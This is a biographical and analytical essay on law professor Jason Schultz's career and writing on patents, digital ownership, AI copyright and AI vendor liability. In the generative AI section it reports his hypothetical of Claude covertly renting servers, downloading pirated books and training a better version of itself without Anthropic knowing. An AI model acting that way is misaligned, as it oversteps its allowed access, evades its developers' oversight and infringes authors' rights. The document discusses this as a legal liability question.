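# Jason Schultz: Career, Law Clinics and Writing on Technology and AI

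## Career: the posts Schultz has held and what he did in them

Jason M. Schultz is an American technology lawyer who teaches at New York University School of Law. He works on what happens to older bodies of law, mainly copyright, patents, privacy and civil rights, when new technology upsets the assumptions behind them. NYU Law's *Technology Law & Policy Clinic Team* lists him as Professor of Clinical Law, director of that clinic and co-director of the Engelberg Center on Innovation Law & Policy, a research center at the law school.

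For most of his first fifteen years as a lawyer, Schultz worked on patents and copyright. He came to AI gradually, through questions about data and discrimination. Readers interested in AI come to him for his views on who owns what a generative model produces, who is responsible when a government agency's use of AI causes harm, and how law schools should train students who will use AI. Singh (2026) asked him about all three in *Jason Schultz On Generative AI in Legal Education*.

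### Law school and the first technology clinic

Schultz earned a bachelor's degree in public policy and women's studies from Duke University in 1993 and a law degree from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2000 (both years are from his entry in Justia's lawyer directory, *Jason Michael Schultz*). At Berkeley, where he enrolled in 1997, he was managing editor of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* and interned for Ronald Whyte, a federal judge in Northern California. He also helped start a course there and has taught versions of it for most of his career.

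The course was a law school clinic, in which students represent real clients, usually without charge, while a professor supervises them. Berkeley already had clinics for death penalty cases and international human rights, among others, but none for technology. Schultz (2024), in *Pam Samuelson and the Emergence of the Technology Law and Policy Clinical*, traces the idea to January 1999, when the law professor Lawrence Lessig sued on behalf of Eric Eldred, an internet publisher, to overturn a statute that had added twenty years to copyright terms. Lessig toured law schools looking for support and pointed the Berkeley students to Openlaw, a Harvard website where volunteers could post research and arguments for the case. Schultz and his classmates tried it but found it frustrating because, unlike their friends in the existing clinics, they had no client, no supervisor and no feedback on their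 work.

Setting up a clinic of their own took some persuasion, because many clinical teachers saw technology law, especially intellectual property, as work for corporations. They asked whether students would end up helping startups raise money, and some had never heard of a public interest technology lawyer. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar on the Berkeley faculty, had already been making the case to her colleagues. She and the students agreed that the clinic would exclude startups, corporations and venture capitalists. Its clients would be librarians, journalists, artists, academic researchers, activists and privacy advocates, and it would choose matters whose outcome could help people beyond the client. Students would serve as lead attorneys.

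The faculty voted to create the clinic in 2000, the year Schultz graduated, and it soon took the name Samuelson Law, Technology & Public Policy Clinic. Schultz wrote his account for a symposium in Samuelson's honor, so it is predictably generous to her, but other sources support the outline. In a job advertisement, *The University of California, Berkeley, School of Law*, McNally-Levine (2017) described the clinic as the first of its kind at an American law school. InfoconDB's *Jason Schultz*, a speaker biography from a few years after his graduation, credits him with helping to found it. Schultz now counts more than thirty such clinics worldwide.

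### Private practice, EFF and the return to Berkeley

After graduating, Schultz clerked for D. Lowell Jensen, a federal district judge in Oakland, and then joined the California offices of Fish & Richardson, a law firm with a large intellectual property practice. According to NYU Law's *Jason Schultz to join Law School faculty* (2013), he litigated trade secret, patent, copyright and trademark cases there for high-tech companies. His own biography of the period on InfoconDB, though, says he spent most of his time invalidating software patents and defending open-source developers.

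At the firm, Schultz encountered Eldred's case again. He co-wrote an amicus brief, a filing by someone who is not a party to the case, for the Internet Archive, the Prelinger Archives and Project Gutenberg, which all had an interest in old works passing out of copyright. The new Berkeley clinic helped with an amicus filing on the same side. The Supreme Court upheld the longer copyright terms in 2003. Amicus briefs have remained central to Schultz's practice. He explains that they suit clinics because each one has a single focus and takes a short time, so students can see it through from start to finish.

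From 2003 to 2007 he was a senior staff attorney at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that litigates and lobbies for civil liberties online. He worked on fair use, reverse engineering, digital locks on media and patent reform, and founded EFF's Patent Busting Project to challenge patents that EFF thought the government should never have granted. He also testified before a House subcommittee on commerce and trade. EFF files that testimony, *Jason Schultz's testimony before Before the U.S. House Committee on Energy*, with its papers on *Huntsman v. Soderbergh*, a dispute between film directors and businesses that sold cleaned-up versions of their films. He kept a tie to EFF after leaving the staff. *Jason Schultz*, a later biography from Without My Consent, lists him as EFF's special counsel.

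Schultz almost certainly returned to Berkeley in 2007. The 2013 announcement of his appointment at NYU dates his arrival on the Berkeley faculty to that year, and Schultz himself says he co-directed the Samuelson Clinic from 2007 to 2013. *Introducing Jason Schultz*, a profile in NYU Law's magazine, instead dates the co-directorship from 2004, when he was a full-time lawyer at EFF. The mistake may have come from his part-time teaching, since he lectured at Berkeley on cyberlaw and intellectual property while at EFF, starting in January 2005 according to Justia. He shared the clinic job with Jennifer Urban, his co-author on a patent license meant to protect open-source companies, though some biographies call him the clinic's director.

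At Berkeley he and his students represented scholars, nonprofits, libraries and small businesses, some of them facing demands from "patent trolls," a critical name for firms that make money by enforcing patents without making the product. The clinic also raised privacy concerns in a copyright case. Authors and publishers had sued Google for scanning millions of library books, then proposed a settlement. The clinic and EFF objected on behalf of people who wrote or published books on subjects such as abortion, sexuality and domestic violence. The settlement would not have stopped Google from recording which pages a reader looked at. Police or an abusive partner might get those records, and readers who feared this might not buy the books, so the objectors had a financial interest in their readers' privacy.

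In 2009, Schultz also organized a conference on social media and criminal justice with Erin Murphy, who taught at Berkeley as well at the time. Facebook and the FBI took part, and public defenders across California adopted a booklet of best practices that came out of it.

### NYU

Schultz came to NYU as a visiting professor for the fall semester of 2012 and started the Technology Law and Policy Clinic while there. On March 18, 2013, NYU Law announced that he would join the faculty that fall as Associate Professor of Clinical Law. Justia lists him at that rank from July 2013 to September 2014 and as Professor of Clinical Law since. His official title includes "Clinical," which Singh's interview omits, and the word describes his job, which is largely supervising students' casework.

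### The White House, from November 2015

Schultz began working in government a full academic year earlier than his biographies suggest. The Engelberg Center's *Jason M. Schultz* lists him as on leave at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, during the 2016–17 academic year. But NYU Law (2015) announced on November 10, 2015, that he had started on November 2, and *DC Dispatch* (2016), the school's interview with him published the following September, describes him as on leave since the previous fall. None of these sources gives the day he left, but he worked for an Obama appointee and had probably left by the time that administration ended on January 20, 2017.

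Schultz was senior adviser on intellectual property and innovation to Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer. President Obama had created Smith's position in 2009 to guide federal policy on technology, data and innovation. When Schultz arrived, NYU Law expected him to concentrate on patents and digital copyright. By the following September, he was also working on health care and data privacy, AI, discrimination through data, and the use of data science in criminal justice.

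The best-documented piece of this work is a May 2016 White House report, *Big Data: A Report on Algorithmic Systems, Opportunity, and Civil Rights*. It rejected the idea that decisions made from data are necessarily fairer than those made by people. Future of Privacy Forum's *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Discrimination* summarizes two ways the report says such decisions can be unfair. The data may be incomplete, out of date or unrepresentative, in which case the system repeats the errors in it. Or the algorithm may turn people away or narrow their choices by a process too opaque for them to follow.

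The White House examined this in case studies on credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice. Credit is the clearest example. Many Americans cannot borrow cheaply because their credit files are thin or empty. A lender could score them on other evidence, and Nextgov's *White House* (2016) mentions phone bills, education and social media connections. That might extend lending to people whom banks had ignored. But friends and schooling tend to reflect existing advantages, so the new score could also widen the old disparity. According to the report, whether the technique reduces discrimination or entrenches it depends on deliberate choices in design and use.

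The report's recommendations were mild. In the accompanying blog post, which The Living Library's *Big Risks, Big Opportunities* quotes at length, the White House said the report was meant to identify problems and start a conversation, not to offer remedies. It asked for more research, more diverse technical leadership, better training, stronger accountability, and standards for government and business. The most concrete proposals were that people subject to a decision should be able to correct the data and appeal the decision.

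People who often disagree responded warmly to the report. Wade Henderson welcomed it on behalf of The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a large civil rights coalition, in *Civil and Human Rights Coalition Applauds Big Data and Civil Rights Report* (2016). Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and critic of harmful algorithms, called it remarkable in *White House report on big data and civil rights* (2016), a post on her blog mathbabe. In *The White House is Starting to Get it Right on Big Data*, New (2016) criticized a 2014 White House report for dwelling on hypothetical harms and found this one much more productive. Some of the goodwill must be because the report proposes no binding rules and is therefore easier to agree with.

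Schultz told NYU Law that he worked closely with Smith, with DJ Patil, the government's chief data scientist, and with Cecilia Muñoz, who ran the Domestic Policy Council, to "pull the report and blog post together." He wanted technologists, civil rights advocates and policy staff each to find their own concerns in the text. Smith, Patil and Muñoz signed the blog post, and it is unclear how much of the report Schultz drafted. Its passages on correction and appeal resemble "Big Data and Due Process," a 2014 paper he wrote with Kate Crawford, a scholar of the social effects of AI. The paper looked to the law of fair hearings for a way to help people harmed by predictions about them. Others shared that idea, so the resemblance at most suggests that Schultz helped write those passages.

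His role in the office's work on AI is less clear. OSTP ran a public initiative on the subject in 2016, and Felten and Lyons (2016) reported 161 responses to its request for comments. Ed Felten, a deputy chief technology officer, and Terah Lyons, a policy adviser, were officers of the subcommittee on machine learning and AI at the National Science and Technology Council, which produced the administration's AI report that October. Schultz was not among the named officers. NYU Law lists AI among his subjects at OSTP, but that does not show that he belonged to a dedicated AI team.

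### AI Now and Canva

Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who then led a research group at Google, founded the AI Now Institute at NYU in 2017 to study AI systems in the social settings where people use them. NYU Law describes a close partnership between the institute and the law school, in which Schultz and Rashida Richardson, AI Now's policy director, worked on civil liberties. Schultz was the institute's lead for law and policy. He held the role by 2018, when *Closing Statements*, an NYU Law interview prompted by that year's revelations about Facebook and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, introduced him as research lead at the "new" institute. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018), published that December, lists him as an author affiliated with AI Now.

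It is unclear when his role at AI Now ended. An undated NYU profile still lists him as Area Lead in Law & Policy for AI Now, and it links to a 2022 conference paper, so someone updated it in 2022 or later. His current biographies from the clinic and the Engelberg Center omit the title. He probably no longer holds it, and the older profile is probably out of date.

Schultz has continued his AI work at NYU in other ways. In Faculty Advance's *Jason Schultz*, he describes working on amicus briefs and comments to regulators with the Engelberg Center and Knowing Machines, a research project on the data behind AI systems. The subjects include worker surveillance, the use of copyrighted works to train AI, and the taking of facial images to build recognition software. In the same profile, he guesses that outside academic life he would work on responsible AI, probably at a startup.

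According to socialscience.international's *Jason Schultz*, Schultz was Global Head of AI Policy at Canva from 2024 to 2025, working with its research, engineering, business and legal teams on responsible AI practices as regulation changed around the world. Canva makes online design software and has remade itself around AI. It had more than 260 million monthly users in 2026, according to Masters of Scale.

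The claim that Schultz held a post at Canva comes only from that biography. Much of the text matches the Engelberg Center's almost word for word, so someone added the Canva paragraph on purpose, which supports the claim. So does the fact that the site also published Singh's interview, since its people had therefore dealt with Schultz directly. But the same page repeats the 2016 starting date for OSTP, so its dates may be unreliable. It is also unclear whether he took leave from NYU for the job. His essay on Samuelson, published in December 2024, identifies him only as a professor at the law school.

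## Who owns inventions, digital copies and AI-made works

For most of his career, Schultz has argued that owners of intellectual property control more than they should. At EFF he attacked patents on methods that programmers were already using. Later he argued on behalf of people who buy digital books and music and then find that they cannot resell or lend them. Generative AI raises the opposite problem, because it can produce work that nobody owns.

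### Patents

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, even people who came up with it independently. The invention must be new and not obvious. Patent Office examiners check this against prior art, meaning earlier public inventions or publications. In software, much of the prior art was in code and mailing lists that examiners were unlikely to find. They also had little time to look. Schultz and Urban (2012), in *Protecting Open Innovation*, put the average review at eight to eighteen hours per patent.

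EFF launched its Patent Busting Project in April 2004, with Schultz in charge. In the newsletter announcing it (EFF (2004)), he said that patent owners had traditionally gone after large companies but were now threatening nonprofits, small businesses and individuals. These targets usually paid because they could not afford a lawyer. The project's founding paper, EFF's *Patent Busting Project*, adds that their payments often funded the next round of threats.

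EFF invited the public to nominate bad patents and received nearly 200 suggestions. In TechNewsWorld's *Electronic Frontier Foundation Targets 'Abusive' Patents*, Schultz says each of the ten he picked had to be very broad, be used by its owner against people without the money to fight, and threaten tools people use to express themselves. Some of the owners protested. Jim Posch, whose company ran Test.com, denied claiming that everyone who gave tests online owed him a fee. He also suggested that EFF's university and corporate donors stood to gain from the campaign.

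EFF planned to collect prior art on each patent and then request a re-examination, in which the Patent Office reconsiders a patent it has already issued. Anyone can ask for one, so EFF did not have to wait for a lawsuit.

One of the ten patents covered a way of giving people their own web addresses. Suppose a university keeps a student's page at university.edu/~alice and wants visitors to reach it at alice.university.edu. It could add an entry for each student to the domain name system, the internet's address directory. With the patented method, it instead makes a single "wildcard" entry that sends all such requests to one server, which uses the name in the request to select the right page.

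The owner, Ideaflood, called itself an "intellectual property holding company." It demanded money from web hosts including LiveJournal, a social network whose three million users each had such an address. It also sued Google and About.com. The case against Google was dismissed, and About.com settled.

To defeat the patent, EFF needed evidence from before August 6, 1999. EFF's *Ideaflood Patent on Personalized Sub-Domains* described what volunteers should look for and suggested foreign internet providers, web hosts and universities with inventive computer science students as possible sources. The wildcard was essential because the applicant had added it to get past an examiner's objection. A volunteer sent in a key reference. EFF also found that developers of Apache, an open-source web server, had discussed the technique on their mailing list more than a year before Ideaflood applied. In EFF's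 *Illegitimate Patent Used to Threaten Website Hosting Companies*, Schultz said that open-source projects could thwart invalid patents in this way, by leaving a public record of their work.

The Patent Office agreed in October 2007 to re-examine the patent. According to EFF, the office rejected all twenty claims as obvious. EFF wrote in its newsletter of June 18, 2009, that the office had announced it would revoke the patent. The new owner, Hoshiko, could still appeal. Schultz had left EFF by then.

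In late 2010, EFF counted nine of its ten target patents as "busted, invalidated, narrowed, or had a reexamination granted." That count is generous, because three of the nine had only reached re-examination. EFF lists two of the others as busted (Ideaflood's and one on recording live concerts), two as invalid and two as narrowed. It lists no result for the tenth, a Nintendo patent, which expired in 2022.

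Even the narrowed patents are debatable successes. Seer Systems owned a patent on distributing music files online, and EFF's prior art against it included a book by the inventor. The Patent Office at first rejected every claim, then accepted versions with extra limits, such as a link to data that users can download in real time. EFF called this a partial victory. Seer Systems (2010) said it was vindicated because the office had upheld its core claims and accepted six new ones. EFF is more specific about what changed, but Seer had a point, because a patent that has survived a challenge can be more intimidating than it was before.

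The work was also slow. Techdirt's *EFF Busts Another Bogus Patent… Five Years Later* welcomed the Ideaflood result but criticized the project for taking almost five years to get rid of two patents. The Patent Office kept issuing new ones during that time.

### The Defensive Patent License

Schultz and Jennifer Urban designed the Defensive Patent License to deal with many patents at once. They credit its basic principles to Brewster Kahle, founder of the Internet Archive. Kahle had worked for the computer maker Thinking Machines, which told him it was patenting his inventions only for defense. At a 2013 event described in the blog post *Defensive Patent License 1.0 birthday* (2013), Kahle recalled that a later owner used the patents offensively.

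Large technology companies often collect patents for defense. If a competitor sues, they can sue back, so both sides have a reason not to sue. Open-source developers mostly had no patents, partly because patents are expensive and many developers think software patents are wrong. Schultz and Urban urged them to get patents anyway and share the protection.

A member of the network gives every other member a free license to all its patents, including any it gets later. It promises not to sue another member unless that member sues first. It can still sue outsiders or charge them for licenses. If it sells a patent, the buyer has to honor the licenses. A member can leave on six months' notice. The licenses it gave stay in force, but the other members can then cancel the ones they gave it. A company can join even if it has no patents.

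Suppose a small software company joins, and a patent troll that is not a member sues it. Neither the company nor any other member can sue back, because the troll makes no product that could infringe their patents. The troll also never agreed to the license, so it does not breach it by suing. Schultz and Urban concede that their license "does not offer a direct defense" here, although Schultz told NYU Law that trolls prey on small open-source companies and that the license would let those companies "circle the wagons."

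The license does help if the troll's patent once belonged to a member. Any member that took a license before the sale is safe, which makes the patent less valuable to a troll. Orrick's *Defensive Patent License to Launch in February 2014* (2013) lists this among the organizers' reasons for the scheme. Members' patents also give examiners easily searchable prior art, which may stop some bad patents from issuing. But the troll can still sue everyone outside the network, so how much the license discourages trolls depends on how many companies join.

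Few seem to have done so. The license started with 23 patents, according to Managing IP's *EFF's Defensive Patent License launches with 23 patents*, and signs of rapid growth after that are hard to find. By comparison, the Open Invention Network, which protects Linux and other core open-source software, had more than 4,000 members by February 2025. Together they owned over three million patents and applications, according to the network's *OIN Surpasses 4000 Community Members* (2025).

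Much of the difference probably comes from what each network asks of its members. The Open Invention Network's license covers only patents that bear on the software it protects. Schultz and Urban asked members to commit all their patents, because they worried that companies would otherwise contribute the worthless ones and keep the dangerous ones. Companies told them before the launch that this was too much. Schultz and Urban suggested compromises, such as letting a company commit only the patents of a named inventor. In a response to the proposal, David Hayes and Eric Schulman suggested a trial period during which a company could leave and take its patents with it. Schultz and Urban liked that idea but saw some risk that members would prolong the trial as long as they could.

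### Digital purchases

Schultz tried to use contracts, through the patent license, to give people more freedom than intellectual property law does, but he thinks sellers of digital media use contracts to give them less. He and law professor Aaron Perzanowski argue this in *The End of Ownership* (2016), which socialscience.international describes as an argument for retaining consumers' property rights.

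They start with how the law treats physical copies. When you buy a printed novel, the author or publisher keeps the copyright, but you own the copy. You cannot print more copies, but you can lend, sell or give away yours without permission. Lawyers call this rule exhaustion, or the first-sale doctrine, because the rights holder's control over a copy runs out once that copy is sold. The US Supreme Court adopted the rule in 1908, after a publisher printed a minimum resale price in a novel and tried to enforce it through copyright.

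This benefits more people than the buyer. Secondhand bookshops and libraries depend on it. It also lets books survive after the publisher loses interest in them, and lets people read without the publisher knowing what they read.

An ebook may cost nearly as much as the printed copy, but the buyer gets far fewer rights. The terms usually say that the customer has a license, not a copy, and cannot transfer it. Software locks enforce the terms, and the seller may be able to take the book back. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles and refunded the buyers after learning that the supplier did not have the rights.

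Most customers do not know they are accepting this, because they clicked a button that said "Buy." They cannot weigh what they are giving up against the price, so sellers have little reason to offer anything better. Perzanowski and Schultz conclude that courts should look at the actual transaction rather than the label used in the terms. A customer who pays once and can keep the book indefinitely should count as an owner and have an owner's rights.

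The best argument against extending exhaustion to ebooks is that each resale could easily replace a new sale. Unlike a worn paperback that has to be mailed, a used ebook is identical to a new one and can reach a buyer anywhere in seconds. The seller might also keep a copy. The US Copyright Office made much the same argument in 2001, when it advised Congress not to extend the rule. Limited licenses can also be cheaper. Someone who wants to read a novel once may prefer a low-priced rental to paying for resale rights they will never use.

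Perzanowski and Schultz do not object to rentals or subscriptions, as long as the seller is honest about them. Someone who sold a file and kept a copy would still be infringing copyright, and software can help ensure that only one person has the file at a time. Buyers may also pay more for something they can resell. The point about honesty is persuasive, but the effect of resale on prices is harder to predict. There has never been a large market in used ebooks that are as good as new, and one could reduce what authors earn.

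US courts have not accepted the argument for resale. ReDigi ran a marketplace where people could sell songs they had bought on iTunes. Its software moved a song from the seller's computer to ReDigi's server piece by piece, deleting each piece from the computer as it went. In *Capitol Records v. ReDigi* (2018), a federal appeals court in New York ruled against ReDigi, even though it assumed that the full song never existed in two places at once. The court reasoned that the song on the server was a new copy, and the first-sale rule lets an owner pass on a copy but not make another. By that reasoning, an owner can still sell the device that holds the song.

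ReDigi also relied on fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. The court rejected this defense because ReDigi was selling the same songs to the same customers as the record companies. In 2024 the same court ruled against the Internet Archive, which scanned printed books and lent the scans, generally one for each printed copy. A right to resell downloads in the United States will probably have to come from Congress.

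Perzanowski and Schultz's complaint about the "Buy" button has been more successful. Since 2025, California has required most sellers who use the word for digital goods to tell customers clearly that they are getting a license.

### Generative AI

In early 2024, Schultz and Kate Crawford published two essays on AI and copyright, "Generative AI is a Crisis for Copyright Law" and "The Work of Copyright Law in the Age of Generative AI." When Singh asked him in August 2026 what the crisis was, Schultz said it may be unclear who the author of a work is, which parts of it can be owned, and who is responsible when an AI system infringes copyright on its own.

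Schultz agrees with the US Copyright Office that only humans can be authors. If you ask a friend to photograph a cat on a bicycle, your friend is the author of the photograph, even though the idea was yours. If you ask an image generator instead, no human fills your friend's role, and Schultz thinks the picture arguably belongs to nobody. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the human-author requirement in 2025. It relied on the Copyright Act and left open whether the Constitution also requires a human author.

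Schultz also says that an image generator may make billions of hidden variations and choose four to show the user. These systems typically build each picture from its own random noise instead, but his point about authorship does not depend on that claim.

Ownership is harder to decide when a work combines human and machine contributions. In 2023 the Copyright Office protected the text and arrangement of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not the individual pictures, which its author, Kris Kashtanova, had made with the image generator Midjourney. Some people want to treat AI output as "work for hire," so that a company could own it as an employer owns what its employees write. Schultz is skeptical because, he says, copyright exists to encourage people to create, and machines do not need encouragement. But the people who pay for the machine's work might need it. A film studio, for example,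 may be less willing to spend money on AI-made scenes if anyone can copy them.

The second problem comes from the rule that nobody can own an idea, only a particular expression of it. Anyone can write about an orphan who fights an evil wizard, but not copy the characters and dialogue of *Harry Potter*. With generative AI, the user may supply only the idea while the model supplies the expression. If the law protects neither the user's idea nor the model's expression, there may be nothing to own, even after hours of prompting.

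Schultz applies this to Anthropic, saying that its model Claude generated most of the code inside Claude. If so, he argues, the company may have little copyright in that code and must rely on keeping it secret. This seems too strong, since engineers who select, arrange and rewrite generated code may have copyright in what they contribute. He then connects this to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation does not copy the stronger model's code, so whether anyone owns the answers matters much more.

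His third problem is liability. He imagines giving Claude a billion dollars and telling it to "get smarter." Claude then rents servers, downloads pirated books and trains a better version of itself without anyone at Anthropic knowing. Schultz says early versions of this behavior have already appeared in security incidents involving Anthropic and OpenAI models.

Under copyright law, a business can be liable for infringement it did not know about if it profited from the infringement and had the right and ability to stop it. But that rule normally requires someone else to have infringed, and a court cannot find a model liable because it is not a person. A court might decide that the user or the company did the copying through the model, but neither chose to download a book. Punishing the model would not help much. Schultz cites Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, who notes that a model has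 no money to take and cannot go to prison. A court could order the model destroyed, but the next one built the same way would probably behave the same way.

Schultz is much calmer about whether companies may train AI on copyrighted works without permission, the question behind most of the lawsuits. He expects the dispute to settle into a predictable pattern, as disputes over earlier copying technologies did. His main comparison is Google Books. In 2012 he, Matthew Jockers and Matthew Sag wrote an amicus brief on behalf of scholars in the Authors Guild's suits over the scanning of library books. They argued that using a computer to find facts about millions of books, such as when writers began to treat "the United States" as singular, does not exploit the expression that copyright protects. Google and HathiTrust, the library partnership that held many of the scans, both won on fair use.

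Schultz's figures for the comparison are unreliable. He says Google used about ten million books, but the appeals court put the number at more than 20 million. He also says AI companies have trained on "maybe a billion books," but Google estimated in 2010 that only about 130 million titles existed in the world.

The early AI rulings gave his prediction some support. In June 2025 a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's training of Claude on books was fair use, but he refused to excuse the company's library of pirated copies. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. That same month another California judge ruled for Meta, but described a theory called market dilution that could help authors in later cases. Under this theory, AI training harms authors because it leads to a flood of machine-written books that crowd out theirs.

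Market dilution is now a central issue in the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. The plaintiffs include the *New York Times*, the Authors Guild and novelists such as George R.R. Martin. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 56 amicus briefs, of which 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support the defendants and 8 support neither side. At least 44 discuss market dilution. Publishers and entertainment unions warned the court about AI-written books taking readers from human authors. Kang's organization, Authors Alliance, replied that this is "ordinary competition."

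EFF agrees with Authors Alliance and told the court that copyright gives Julia Quinn no right to keep AI-assisted romance novels off the market, even if readers choose them over *Bridgerton*, as long as they do not infringe her books. McSherry and Noble (2026) explain in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* that EFF filed its brief to defend the public, including researchers, journalists and people with disabilities, who also rely on fair use. EFF's position is close to the one Schultz took in the Google Books litigation, though EFF seems more worried than he is that courts will change the rule.

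Schultz is reassured that most large AI companies now stop their models from repeating more than a line or two of a book. But market dilution can happen without repetition. A model could write thousands of romance novels without copying a sentence from anyone and still take readers from the authors whose books it was trained on. Google Books helped people find books and did not write new ones, so its court victory is little guide to how this kind of harm will be treated. The law on training may well become predictable, as Schultz expects, but AI companies could still have to pay for books that Google scanned for free.

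## When government relies on a vendor's AI, who answers for the harm

People who lose public benefits because of faulty software can usually sue the government agency that used it, but not the company that built it. Schultz and Kate Crawford think courts should sometimes hold the company responsible too. They draw much of their support for this view from a Michigan lawsuit that was at an early stage when they wrote and later settled.

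### Earlier proposals

In "Big Data and Due Process" (2014), Crawford and Schultz drew on procedural due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair chance to contest a government decision that takes away liberty or property. They wanted similar protections against harmful predictions based on personal data, including predictions by private companies. Under their proposal, someone who lost a job or a loan because of such a prediction could find out about it and challenge it before a neutral decision-maker.

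As AI Now's law and policy lead, Schultz focused on government. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), which he wrote with Crawford, Dillon Reisman and Meredith Whittaker, proposed that agencies assess their automated decision systems and tell the public enough to judge whether each was appropriate. Schultz and his co-authors hoped this would also teach officials how to buy such systems.

*Litigating Algorithms*, from the same year, came out of a workshop that AI Now ran with EFF and an NYU law center on race and inequality. It examined lawsuits over government algorithms and found that people had won some of them against agencies. None of the cases included a claim against the vendor.

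In "Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" (2019), Schultz, Crawford and Rashida Richardson examined thirteen places that had used or developed crime-prediction software while their police were under investigation or court supervision for unlawful conduct. They warned that software trained on those departments' records could repeat the abuses.

### The accountability gap

In *AI Systems as State Actors*, published in the *Columbia Law Review*, Crawford and Schultz (2019) consider how to hold the vendors legally accountable. They use "AI" broadly, to cover both machine learning and simpler programs that score or classify people. According to a footnote in the paper, Schultz's role at the White House was on OSTP's AI policy team, and he contributed to some of its reports.

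Crawford and Schultz begin with government agencies that outsource important decisions to AI systems built or run by private vendors. A vendor may train a system on one state's data and then sell it, with its errors, to another state. People harmed by the system sue the agency, which made the official decision. But the agency often cannot explain the result or fix the program, and the vendor may treat the code as a trade secret. Crawford and Schultz describe the usual official position as "we cannot be responsible for something we don't understand." A court can order the agency to stop using the system, but the vendor can still sell it elsewhere. Crawford and Schultz call this the accountability gap, because no one can be held responsible.

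They want courts to close it with the state action doctrine, which determines when the Constitution binds a private party as it binds the government. If a vendor counts as a state actor, people whose federal rights it violates can sue it under Section 1983, a federal civil rights statute that allows suits against those acting under state authority.

This could greatly affect compensation. States are generally immune from suits for damages in federal court. Officials have qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. A private company cannot claim qualified immunity, so a vendor may be the only defendant that can be made to pay.

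### Four disputes

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and needs help with bathing and going to the bathroom. In 2008 a nurse working for Arkansas's Medicaid program approved 56 hours of home care a week for her, the maximum. In 2016 an assessor asked similar questions but entered Dobbs's answers into software on a laptop. Her care fell to 32 hours, and nobody could tell her why. Hundreds of other disabled people in Arkansas also lost hours. Nobody discovered until the litigation that the software misjudged the needs of people with conditions such as cerebral palsy. A court barred the state from using it, and plaintiffs in Idaho won a similar case, but neither lawsuit included the vendors.

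The Houston school district rated teachers with software from SAS Institute that compared their students' results with statewide figures. When the teachers' union sued the district, SAS let one expert see the system in the company's office on its laptop, with only a pen and paper for notes. A federal judge allowed the due process claim to go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district settled and stopped using the software.

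A judge in a juvenile case in Washington, D.C., refused to admit a violence risk assessment that nobody had properly validated, but the ruling did not stop other judges from using it. Crawford and Schultz acknowledge that the assessment was not part of an AI system, so the case is useful mainly as an analogy for the risk scores that many courts now get from software.

The Michigan dispute was the largest. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million system that searched for fraud in current claims and those from the previous six years. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court described one of the system's methods, "income spreading." If a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income for the other eight, MiDAS averaged the money over all thirteen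 weeks and flagged her for hiding $500 a week.

It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. Anyone who failed to answer within ten days or chose an answer such as "I needed the money" could receive a finding of deliberate fraud. The agency demanded the benefits back, added a penalty of up to four times that amount, and collected by taking tax refunds and wages. Michigan's auditor general later reviewed 22,427 of these findings and determined that over 93% did not involve fraud.

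Patti Jo Cahoo and four other claimants sued agency officials and three companies in 2017. FAST Enterprises had built MiDAS, SAS had supplied fraud detection software to work with it, and the consulting firm CSG Government Solutions had managed the project. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* the following year, the federal trial court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to dismiss the constitutional claims against the companies. It held that SAS and CSG could be state actors if the plaintiffs' allegations were true. FAST had not yet contested whether it was a state actor.

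### Three tests for a state actor

Courts have no single way of deciding whether a private party is a state actor, but they commonly use three tests.

Under the **public function** test, a company can be a state actor if it does something that governments have traditionally and exclusively done. Crawford and Schultz's best precedent is *West v. Atkins* (1988), in which the Supreme Court ruled that a private doctor whom North Carolina had hired to treat prisoners was a state actor. Other doctors existed, but the prisoner could not go to them, and the state could not escape its duty to provide medical care by hiring a contractor. By the same reasoning, it should not matter that many companies make fraud detection software, because a Michigan claimant could not choose whose software the agency used.

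Vendors can argue that they only supply a tool, just as a company that sells a scalpel to a prison hospital is not responsible for the surgery. Crawford and Schultz answer that some AI does more of what the doctor did, because it supplies the judgment. They point to a tool from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which scores the danger to a child from 1 to 20 using databases on jails, welfare and psychiatric services. Their answer is convincing for MiDAS, which could reach a finding with no human involved, but less so for the Allegheny tool, since a child welfare worker can disagree with a score.

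The Supreme Court has also made the public function test hard to meet. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), it held that a private company running public access television channels was not a state actor, and stressed that very few functions qualify. Running nursing homes and providing special education do not. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that a company becomes a state actor when it takes over a constitutional responsibility from the government, a position much closer to what Crawford and Schultz need.

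They still think the case for treating AI vendors as performing public functions "could be quite strong." The Michigan ruling gives them mixed support. The judge wrote that the public-function category "plays no role here," because the Sixth Circuit confines it to functions such as holding elections and taking land for public use. But he also described running unemployment benefits as a power traditionally reserved to the state, and counted that against CSG.

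Compulsion can also make a private party a state actor, if the government forced or strongly encouraged what the party did. In Houston, the state supplied the test scores, and the federal government made this kind of teacher rating a condition of grants. In the home care cases, state and federal rules determined much of the programs' logic. The plaintiffs in Michigan said the state had encouraged CSG's work on the fraud system.

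Tighter agency control over the design makes it easier to call a vendor a state actor under this test, but it also makes it easier for the vendor to say that the agency caused the harm. FAST later used that defense.

Under the third test, **joint participation**, courts ask whether the company and the government were so entwined that they acted together. This was the strongest argument in Michigan. SAS said it was an independent contractor that had provided software. But its contract required it to test the system, fix defects and work with the state on improvements, all under the direction of state project managers. CSG's contract made it responsible for "utilizing and mentoring" state employees.

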